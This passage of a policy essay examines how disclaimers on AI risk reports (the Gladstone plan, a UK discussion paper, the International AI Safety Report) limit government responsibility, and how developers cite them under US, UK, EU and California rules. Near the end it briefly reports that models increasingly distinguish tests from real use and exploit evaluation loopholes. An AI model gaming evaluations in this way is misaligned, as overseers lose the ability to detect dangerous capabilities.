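Read strictly, Gladstone's notice can't be quite true, because the plan shares some views with the US government. Harris and colleagues and the Biden White House both thought that advanced AI brought great opportunities along with risks that the government had to manage. The notice makes more sense as a warning not to use the plan as evidence of what the government thinks.

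DSIT denied only that its discussion paper stated government policy. Most of the paper describes what AI can do and what experts expect, and a department can believe all of that without having a policy on it. An official who thought every sentence correct could therefore have approved the disclaimer honestly.

The disclaimer in Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) has the weakest wording. "Does not necessarily represent" would be true whether all the supporting governments agreed with the whole report or none did. Attributing the 2026 report to the British government is therefore only unsupported, whereas attributing the Gladstone plan to the US government contradicts the plan's cover.

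A person can also be responsible for a report without holding every view in it. The 2026 notice covers Bengio, yet he has "ultimate responsibility" for the text, even where he would have weighed the evidence differently from the writers. DSIT's notice excludes the paper's reviewers and names no author, so DSIT is responsible as publisher and is the only party a reader can contact about a mistake.

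None of the three notices bears on whether the report is right. Economists at central banks publish papers with similar notices, and nobody concludes that their figures are wrong. The notice was not the State Department's verdict on Gladstone's plan, so critics can't discredit the warnings by saying that even the department disowned them. Wording this routine does not help anyone tell good reports from bad ones.

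### Answering for outside work in the United States

In the United States, a disclaimer can have a legal effect because it helps determine whether an agency is responsible for the quality of something an outsider wrote. In 2000 Congress added a provision, now known as the Information Quality Act, to a spending law. It required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, to write guidelines on the information agencies give the public. OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) require agencies to check before release that information is useful for its purpose, accurate, unbiased and secure against tampering, and to let affected people seek corrections.

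An agency becomes answerable for an outsider's work if it distributes the work in a way that "reasonably suggests that the agency agrees" with it, told the outsider to release it, or had the authority to review and approve it before release. Paying for the work does not by itself make the agency answerable, even if the government keeps the copyright, as long as the researcher decides whether to publish and what to write. To avoid confusion, OMB advised researchers to add a notice that the "views are mine, and do not necessarily reflect the view" of the agency. Because American officials recommended this wording, "not necessarily" is not a sign that the agency partly agrees.

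If the State Department only paid for the Gladstone plan, it has no obligations to the public under these rules, because the company released the plan itself. But the plan was "produced for review" by the department. If the contract let officials approve the text before publication, the department sponsored the release, and a disclaimer on the cover would not change that. The answer can only be found in the contract. The disclaimer matters more on the advisory board's report about AI and arms control. The department announced that report itself, so without the disclaimer readers might reasonably have assumed that the department agreed with the report.

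A disclaimer's protection lasts only until the agency uses the work. In a memorandum to departments, *Agency Draft Information Quality Guidelines*, Graham (2002) commended wording drafted by the Environmental Protection Agency. Under that draft, information that was exempt when an outsider first released it would come under the rules if the agency later adopted, endorsed or used it to support a regulation or other decision. The Department of Transportation proposed to apply the same standard to figures the public submits about a proposed rule. If the State Department had relied on Gladstone's claims to justify a new export rule, it would have had to defend those claims despite the disclaimer on the cover. Linking to the plan on Gladstone's website would not alone have made the department answerable, because OMB's definition of information excludes links to what others publish.

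*Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (Vought, 2019) reinforced this for science. An agency that uses outside data or models to support a policy must follow OMB's rules on peer review. The strictest standards apply to "influential" information. In a policy decision, information is influential if the agency would have struggled to reach the same result without it. OMB generally presumes that work is objective if it has been through formal, independent, external peer review, though a challenger can rebut this. An American agency that relied on the International AI Safety Report could point to the report's many outside reviewers. A challenger could answer that some of those reviewers were governments and AI companies, and that the public cannot see their comments.

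Answering requests for correction under the Information Quality Act is a modest burden for agencies. People who request a correction must prove that they are right, and they can appeal a refusal. They can challenge facts, data and methods but not the policy based on them, according to OMB's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023), a set of answers to agencies' questions. The agency decides how much to correct, and a list of errors is often enough. NIST (2019) committed to replying within 120 days unless the requester agrees to wait longer. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the Act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information, so a refusal is hard to challenge in court.

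These rules probably matter more for CAISI's tests of AI models than for the Gladstone plan. NIST publishes the results as its own work, so a developer that thought the centre had misreported its model's score could ask for a correction. A disclaimer that the results are not policy would be no defence, because the rules are about whether the information is sound. The rules would also cover an American paper like DSIT's, because a department would have written and distributed it.

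The rules may soon change. The U.S. House of Representatives has passed the *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*, which would require OMB to update its guidelines within a year of the bill becoming law.

### Notices in court and in Europe

A disclaimer may also matter if someone offers a government report as evidence in an American court. Courts usually exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true, but Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) makes an exception for public records. In a civil case, the exception covers "factual findings from a legally authorized investigation", unless the other side shows that the source or the circumstances make them untrustworthy. The Supreme Court held in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988) that these findings can include an investigator's conclusions and opinions if they are based on a factual investigation.

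Staff papers are harder to get admitted as evidence. In *Smith v. Isuzu Motors* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude memoranda by employees of the federal highway safety agency, because they contained the views of individual staff and the agency had not accepted them. A contractor is not even a public office, so whoever offers its report would probably have to show that the agency had adopted its findings. The rule does not mention disclaimers, but Gladstone's notice would be good evidence that the State Department had not adopted the findings in its plan. Much of the plan also consists of forecasts and proposals, which are not findings of fact. One of CAISI's test results would have a better chance of being admitted, because a federal office ran the test and published the result.

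The European Commission's standard notice on studies it buys from outsiders is broader than any of the three in the table. It states that the authors' views "do not necessarily reflect the official opinion of the Commission", that the Commission does not guarantee the accuracy of the data, and that nobody acting for the Commission is responsible for how others use the information. The notice is the nearest European counterpart to the wording that OMB recommended. The Commission does not suggest that a study is wrong, but it declines to vouch for it, a point the three notices do not address.

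Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics sets quality standards for official statistics, so it is a partial counterpart to the American guidelines. It does not cover papers like the discussion paper, which mostly reports expert judgement about what AI might do.

### How journalists and databases read the notices

Several publications have mistaken the standing of these reports, each time by making a report seem more official than it was.

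Some of the mistakes about the Gladstone plan came from shortening. TweakTown first correctly described the report as "commissioned by the US State Department", but dropped "commissioned" two paragraphs later. The story's web address attributes the warning to the US government itself. CNN had quoted a State Department official as stressing that the report did not represent the government's views. The Business Standard, a Bangladeshi newspaper, retold CNN's story in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans* and wrote that the report "does not necessarily reflect" those views. The official had ruled out attributing the report to the government, but the newspaper's readers learned only that the government might not agree with all of it.

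*Government Commissioned Report* (2024), in the insurance trade publication Claims Journal, has a more careful headline. It accurately describes the report as commissioned by the government, then gives the finding that AI is creating new categories of weapons of mass destruction. But the headline does not name Gladstone, so a hurried reader could still take the finding as the government's.

The British press had more excuse, because the government had promoted the discussion paper as something it "officially publishes". Landi (2023), in *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*, an article in the Independent, called the paper "the Government's evaluation" and offered a look at "what the UK believes". He also mixed the paper's findings with lines from Rishi Sunak's speech of the same day, though only the speech stated official positions. He conveyed the paper's content more accurately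 than its status, reporting that many experts thought an existential threat unlikely.

Databases have a different problem, because every document has to fit one of their categories. Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology adopted International Artificial Intelligence safety report* records the 2025 report as "adopted" by DSIT on the day of its publication. The entry classifies the report as a "design requirement" that regulates AI development, and DSIT as a regulatory body. DSIT published the report but adopted none of it, and the entry's own description ends with a note that the report recommends no specific policies. "Adopted" may simply be the database's term for any finished document, much as AGORA marked the White House plan "enacted". But someone searching the database for British rules on AI design would find the report listed as one, and would have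 to read the description to discover the error.

Even Princeton, which had helped to write the report, mislabelled it. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, an article by Ali for the university's school of public affairs, called the 2025 edition "a recently released U.K. government report" in a sentence about its hundred expert contributors. This is an easy abbreviation, since the British government published the report. But Princeton's Sayash Kapoor, who led one of its sections, told Ali that its value lay in showing a global consensus among experts with "wildly different opinions", which few readers would expect from one government's document.

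These cases show how the mistakes happen but not how often, because only misreadings attract attention. To measure how many readers heed a notice, researchers would have to give some people a report with the notice and others the same report without it, then ask both groups whose views it states. They would also need to test news stories about the report, since most people who heard of the Gladstone plan never saw its cover.

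### Whether disclaimers let governments avoid responsibility

Critics can object that a disclaimer lets a government spread a message without answering for it. The government gives the warning attention that only a government can attract. Journalists leave out the disclaimer, so the public hears an official warning. If the forecast proves wrong, or someone asks why ministers did so little about a danger they had publicised, they can point to the disclaimer.

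The events of October 2023 fit this objection fairly well. The British government published papers in which officials could not rule out an existential threat from future AI, and it advertised the papers as a national first. Sunak said in his speech that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". The government could therefore take credit for facing the danger and for staying calm about it, while the papers committed it to nothing. This may not have been deliberate, since the civil servants who wrote the disclaimer and the press officers who wrote the announcement may never have compared the two.

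Graham worried about a similar manoeuvre in 2002. OMB's guidelines exempt press releases, and he warned agencies that a broad exemption would create "an incentive to misuse press releases to circumvent information quality standards". He preferred to exempt a release only if the agency had already published the same information in a form the rules covered, and he wanted the same limit on testimony to Congress.

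Defenders of disclaimers reply that without them governments would censor reports or publish fewer of them. If publishing a report meant agreeing with it, a department would have to clear every sentence with everyone entitled to object, including ministers with a stake in the conclusions. This kind of approval is slow at the climate panel even when the governments want a text. Outside experts would lose most, because a government could not leave them free to reach their own conclusions if it had to agree with them.

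A recent American dispute gives this reply some support. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to follow rules for using and communicating scientific data, which the law firm Akin summarises in *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). One rule, which few scientists would oppose, bars employees from knowingly relying on information that results from scientific misconduct. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, allege that agencies have since used the "gold standard" as a reason to remove scientific information from public view. This is one side's account, since they work for a group that monitors changes to federal environmental websites and wrote for an advocacy organisation's blog. If they are right, officials who dislike a finding can use a duty to vouch for science as grounds for withdrawing it. But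 a disclaimer might not have kept the material public, because an administration that wants something off its websites can usually find another reason.

The reply is much stronger for reports by outsiders than for reports by officials. A civil servant's paper goes through clearance anyway, and a department can say that it stands by the evidence without making policy. The British government came close to this with AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2023, DSIT could have stated on the discussion paper that it believed the paper summarised the evidence fairly and that the paper did not set policy. Ministers were already boasting about the summary, so they had little to lose, and the statement would have made the government answerable for the facts.

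Under OMB's guidelines, an agency's responsibility for outside work depends on whether the way it distributes the work suggests agreement, and a disclaimer is only one sign among others. On a plain reading, an agency that launched a contractor's report with a minister's praise and a promise of action could not avoid responsibility just by printing a disclaimer on the inside cover. Britain has no such test for reports like these, so the public has to compare the disclaimer with the launch for itself.

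Much of the objection is about what governments do after publication. If the State Department had replied to Gladstone's plan as the British government did to Clifford's, accepting or rejecting each main proposal with reasons, critics could have held the department to its reply, and the disclaimer on the cover could have stayed as it was.

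## The authority a report lends to a developer that cites it

An AI developer that cites a government-linked report hopes readers will trust the developer's claim more. Readers may do so because they respect the report's authors and evidence, because they think a government agrees, or because they think the law has settled the matter. Only the first is a good reason to trust a claim that cites the Gladstone plan, the British discussion paper or the International AI Safety Report, and the three reports deserve different amounts of respect.

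### Expert, official and legal authority compared

The table rates the three reports, with two government documents for comparison.

| Report | Expert authority | Official authority | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone plan (commissioned) | Moderate: many interviews and workshops, but readers cannot inspect most of the evidence | Very low: one bureau asked the question | None |
| UK discussion paper (government-written) | Fairly high for 2023: specialist reviewers and full references | Low: a department published it and denied that it was policy | None |
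| International AI Safety Report 2026 (convened) | High: over 100 experts and outside review | Low: governments supported the work without adopting the findings | None |
| AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report (government-written) | High on what the tests measured | Fairly high on the results, which the government presented as true | None |
| America's AI Action Plan (policy) | Low as evidence, since it mostly lists aims and actions | High: it is the administration's policy | None for developers until an agency acts |

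These ratings are rough and apply to whole reports, so a particular claim may deserve more or less trust than the report it comes from. The legal column is the same for every report because neither expertise nor official status makes a report binding.

How much expert authority a report lends also depends on who cites it. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that several AI companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also relied on companies' own security analyses for evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. If a company that added those safeguards cites the report to support its concern about biological weapons, some of that support comes from its own test results. The citation still adds some support, because the report's writers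 judged the companies' evidence good enough to include. But a reader who treats the company and the report as two independent sources counts part of the evidence twice.

Independence from governments can give a report more expert authority but less official authority. No government could delete a sentence from the International AI Safety Report, so readers need not wonder whether ministers kept only the findings they liked. But that also means no government has to answer for what the report says. Governments do have to answer for the climate panel's summaries, because they approve the text, though readers may wonder what they removed.

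In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School brought together a group of experts. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the group concluded that no single institution or process could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks, because it would have to meet too many conflicting requirements. Carnegie also judged AI's effects harder to measure than those of climate change and more bound up with rivalry between states. Line-by-line approval of an AI report would therefore probably be even slower than it is for climate reports.

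A report can still have both kinds of authority if the government acts after the authors have finished, as the British government did with Clifford's plan. Any government could do the same with the International AI Safety Report by announcing which findings it accepts, without changing the text. But experts who hope for an endorsement may write what they expect a minister to approve.

### The tempting argument, premise by premise

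A developer that attributes one of these reports to "the government" is relying on an argument like this:

1. The report's authors judge that a threat from AI is serious (or slight).
2. A government commissioned, published or backed the report.
3. A government holds the views in any report that it commissions, publishes or backs.
4. So the government holds that the threat is serious (or slight).

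The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The third premise is the weak one, and writers seldom state it. The Claims Journal headline, for example, left readers to infer it.

The third premise fails for a commissioned report because commissioning a report does not commit a government to its conclusions. In Gladstone's case, the commission is evidence only that one bureau, in 2022, thought the danger worth paying someone to study.

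The premise that a government believes what its report says is more plausible for the British discussion paper, since officials do not usually write things they think are false. But officials can report an expert's opinion without sharing it. A developer may conclude that the department thought the paper good enough to inform a summit of ministers and companies.

The governments behind the International AI Safety Report agreed to support it before it had any findings, and they have not since committed themselves to its text. Their support shows only that they wanted a shared account of the evidence and, for the 2026 edition, that 29 of them were willing to be named as supporters.

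Sometimes an earlier premise is also false. Much of the discussion paper describes disagreement among experts, so a developer who cites it for the claim that loss of control is a serious threat has misreported it, whether or not the paper states government policy. The second premise is false when a developer claims US backing for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, because the United States declined to be listed.

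A developer has a better argument if it claims only that governments usually agree with what they publish, but this should change a reader's beliefs only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader sees a 50 per cent chance that a department agrees with a paper's main claim, and that the department would publish 90 per cent of the papers it agreed with and 60 per cent of the others. Learning that the department published the paper should raise the reader's estimate to 60 per cent. If the department published both kinds equally often, which a disclaimer makes easier, publication would be no evidence of agreement. The reader could still infer that officials did not think the claim absurd.

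### Citations in practice

Safety frameworks are now common among the leading developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks in March 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, though xAI's was still a draft.

These documents mainly concern the developer's own models, so a general report can offer them only limited support. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets capability thresholds for five dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues have sections on close counterparts of all but advanced autonomy. The overlap is not evidence that Microsoft borrowed the list, since both documents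 appeared in February 2026 and governments had already named misuse, control and cybersecurity as frontier risks at Bletchley. Microsoft could cite the report to explain why it tracks these dangers, but it would need other evidence to show that its thresholds are in the right place.

Outside experts can also examine a company's models directly, which is more relevant to the company's claims than any general report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a section on external review of the company's own risk reports. Anthropic says that in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. Readers could still ask who paid for a favourable review, but it would at least concern the model that the developer is releasing.

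The developer Microsoft has cited one of the three main reports, the International AI Safety Report. In *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit*, Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that the report deserved close review by everyone who wants to use advanced AI. Other institutions have also cited the main reports. Gladstone AI cited its own plan in its June 2024 press release. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, discussed the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). California's legislature cited the report of the governor's expert working group in the opening findings of its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces.

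| Who cites | Wording | Claim the citation supports | Standing the wording implies | Standing the report has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A "synthesis of research" | Developers should help close gaps in the evidence | A review by experts | The same |
| Gladstone AI | "our State Department-commissioned Action Plan" | Improving certain practices is urgent for national security | A plan the department wanted, and perhaps agreed with | Commissioned, with a notice that the views are the authors' |
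| ITU | "a scientific foundation for informed policymaking" | The world is giving priority to AI safety standards | Science that governments can build on | A review by experts that no government has adopted |
| California legislature | "the Governor's California Report on Frontier AI Policy" | Advances in AI could pose catastrophic risk | The governor's own report | Written by independent academics at the governor's request |

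Crampton's wording is the most accurate of the four. She also credited the British government with a "foundational investment" in the report, a phrase that describes the government's support without attributing the findings to it. However, Microsoft had reviewed a draft, which matters when weighing its praise.

The Gladstone sentence is true, but in the press release it comes directly after a warning that improvement is "a national security imperative", so the department's name seems to support the warning. ITU's description is also fair, but its next sentence is about what the EU's AI Act "mandates", so a hurried reader could mistake the research review and the law for two standards of the same kind.

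The California legislature was free to describe the academics' report as it chose, and its own finding is official regardless of who wrote the report. A developer that wants an official statement of concern can therefore cite the legislature directly. In another finding, the legislature recorded "concern" that advanced AI developed without reasonable precaution could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including through biological attacks and loss of control.

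We know of no leading developer that has cited the Gladstone plan, but only a search through every version of every framework and model document could confirm that none has.

### What the Seoul commitments ask

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and a Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them.

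The companies agreed that these thresholds "should be defined with input from trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. The UK government put this a little more firmly in its press release, writing that companies "will take input" from such actors.

None of the three main reports would count as input from a home government. The British discussion paper would not because none of the sixteen companies has its headquarters in Britain. The Gladstone plan has an American sponsor, but the State Department did not adopt its proposals, so an American company that followed them would be taking advice from Gladstone. The International AI Safety Report does not represent any government's view on where thresholds belong. A company could argue that Gladstone or Bengio's team counts among the "trusted actors", because the wording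 does not limit the term to governments. But reading a published report is a weak form of input, and the company would have a stronger case if it had consulted either group about its own thresholds.

The companies also promised to take into account "emerging best practice, international standards, and science" on assessing and reducing AI risk. A company can use a disclaimed report to keep that promise, and the International AI Safety Report is well suited to this. A report's value for this purpose depends on the quality of its research, so the company would not need any government's agreement.

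Companies must also explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their risks. A company could honestly answer that no government took part, but citing a report written without any knowledge of the company's models would not properly answer the question.

The commitments are easy to cite wrongly. GOV.UK labels the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) "Guidance", but the commitments are promises that companies made and two governments announced. If one of those companies said its framework followed British government guidance, it would be citing, in part, its own promise.

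In a separate statement at the same summit, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without appropriate safeguards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Unlike the three reports, this statement was adopted by governments. It is good evidence that they took severe risks seriously in 2024, though they had not yet set any thresholds.

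### What California's law asks

SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The summary by the Governor of California (2025) uses stronger wording, in which the framework describes how the company "has incorporated" standards. The statute's wording leaves more room for a company to explain that it uses some standards and not others.

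A standard sets out requirements that an organisation can check itself against. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares developers' frameworks with international risk management standards in this way. The same comparison would be difficult with any of the three reports, because Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, DSIT mostly describes capabilities and opinions, and Gladstone addresses its main proposals to the US government. The law does not define "standards", so a company's lawyers might argue for a looser reading. Citing Bengio's chapter on risk management as evidence of industry best practices would be safer.

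A disclaimed report can still acquire legal force in California if a developer writes it into its own framework, because the law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company writes that it will follow a particular recommendation from the Gladstone plan, it must do so, even though the State Department never agreed with the recommendation. If it writes only that the plan "informed" its thinking, it has promised almost nothing.

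Wording also matters because the law forbids developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage it. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A developer that falsely claimed the government had judged its model safe could well break this rule. Falsely claiming that the government had warned of AI disasters in general is less likely to break it, because the rule concerns risks from the developer's own models. Even so, a company that misattributed the Gladstone plan would struggle to argue that its mistake was reasonable, because the notice is on the plan's first page.

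California law also lets some federal documents acquire legal effect. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting serious safety incidents are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will meet the federal standards instead, and it breaks California law if it fails to meet them. Voluntary guidance would thus bind the companies that chose it. The Gladstone plan's proposals could not qualify unless a federal body first issued them as federal guidance.

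### What the European Code asks

According to CSET, companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gain a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that demonstrate compliance with the AI Act in other ways. However, the code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

The chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models. Signatories must gather model-independent information about each systemic risk, meaning information that does not come from testing the model in question. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, suggests methods such as literature reviews, forecasts and expert panels. All three main reports would be reasonable sources for a literature review. Their disclaimers would not disqualify them, because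 a signatory collecting evidence does not need a government's consent to use it.

A source's official status matters earlier, when signatories list the risks a model might pose. They must take into account relevant information from the EU's AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, or other initiatives that the AI Office has "endorsed for this purpose". This panel advises on the AI Act and is separate from the UN's panel. If the AI Office endorsed the International AI Safety Report as a source, signatories would have to take relevant information from it into account. They would not have to agree with it, and the endorsement would not make its findings the Commission's own. The AI Office could give the same status to almost any work, including one with a disclaimer, although it would have little reason to choose a plan for American legislation.

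Signatories must also describe "whether and, if so, by what process" input from outsiders, including governments, affects their decisions to go ahead with a model. As in Seoul, a company may answer that it has no such process.

A literature review is also only one step in the analysis. Signatories must test the model, work out how it could cause harm, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and monitor the model after release. The literature is supposed to guide the design of the tests, so it cannot replace them. A company that cited Bengio's report at length but did no testing would not meet the Code's terms.

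### One sentence, corrected three ways

The following example is invented. An imaginary developer opens its safety framework with the sentence "The government has found that advanced AI poses catastrophic risks." It does not name the government, so the sentence could rest on any of the three reports. Corrected versions might read as follows:

- **Gladstone plan:** "In a 2024 plan commissioned by the US State Department, the company Gladstone AI argued that advanced AI is creating risks comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. The plan does not reflect the department's views."
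- **UK discussion paper:** "In a 2023 discussion paper that was not a statement of policy, the British technology department described catastrophic loss of control over AI as hypothetical and hotly disputed."
- **International AI Safety Report:** "The independent experts who wrote the 2026 report concluded that some risks at the frontier of AI are already causing documented harm, and that others are uncertain but could be severe. The report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it."

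The verb had to change as well as the subject. "Found" suggests an investigation with a result, which doesn't fit any of the three reports very well, since the Gladstone report argued a case, the DSIT paper summarised a debate and the Bengio report reviewed research. "Poses catastrophic risks" also had to go from the second and third versions, because neither report is that definite. The developer would probably think the corrected sentences made a weaker opening, and the strength they lose is roughly the authority it had gained by attributing the claim to "the government".

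The developer could leave the government out of the sentence and write "Gladstone AI argued in 2024," which is shorter, accurate and needs no disclaimer. If it wants a government as the subject, it should cite a text that a government adopted, such as the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and match its claim to that text.

### Citing a report for reassurance

Developers have reason to cite reports to reassure as well as to warn, since a customer or regulator may want to hear that a danger is remote. But if the British government did not adopt the discussion paper's warnings, it did not adopt the paper's doubts either. If a developer wrote "the British government regards loss of control as hypothetical", that sentence would need the same correction as the alarming one, and the corrected versions would be identical.

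A developer could easily quote the International AI Safety Report selectively for reassurance. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that AI progress could slow or plateau before 2030, but the same sentence gives equal room to progress continuing at its current rate or accelerating dramatically. They also write that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of harms such as AI-assisted fraud and blackmail remain limited. A developer could cite this as though the harms were rare, but the report calls them well documented, and the data are limited because nobody has counted them properly.

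Test results are a weaker basis for reassurance than for alarm. If a model helps a tester plan an attack, the test has shown that it can, but if it does not help, the test may have missed the capability. Bengio and colleagues warn that such misses have become more likely, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A developer that cites a government institute's failure to find a danger should report how hard the institute looked, and should not conclude from that failure that the danger does not exist.

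An outdated reassurance is also more dangerous than an outdated warning, because it may lead a company to drop necessary precautions rather than take needless ones. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. A developer that later cited the half-hour figure as the limit of what agents can do would ignore the trend reported in the same sentence.

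Europe's Code allows for this to some extent. Its drafters expect that signatories will often need methods for assessing and reducing risk that are at least state of the art, unless they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk with simpler ones. A sentence from a general report, whether or not a government backs it, could hardly do that for a particular model.

### Whether accurate citation is enough

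The best defence of the developers is that citing a disclaimed report accurately is ordinary scholarship. Researchers routinely cite commissioned studies and staff papers without asking whether the sponsor agreed. If companies could cite only official positions, they could cite a minister's speech but not Bengio's report, which would push them away from evidence and towards political statements.

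The reply is right about the evidence. A developer that writes "Bengio and colleagues report", gives the edition and represents the finding fairly does nothing wrong and needs no government's permission. The reply is also right that a developer may mention a government's part in a report. People normally disclose who paid for a study, and readers of the Gladstone plan are better off knowing about the State Department's contract.

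It is less persuasive about the settings in which developers write. Academics who write journal articles expect reviewers to check their references and rivals to dispute them. A developer's safety framework may be reviewed only by the company's own staff before it reaches customers, investors and officials, many of whom will never open the cited report. The company also benefits if these readers take "government-commissioned" to mean "government-approved". The framework can therefore contain no false statements and still leave a false impression, as Gladstone's press release nearly did.

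A developer can easily avoid this. If it mentions the government's role, it should mention the disclaimer in the same sentence or the next, so that readers don't get the prestige without the qualification. It should do this both for reports it likes and for those it finds inconvenient. If the evidence for its claim would be just as strong without the government's name, as it would be for most findings in the three reports, the developer should ask itself why it included the name.
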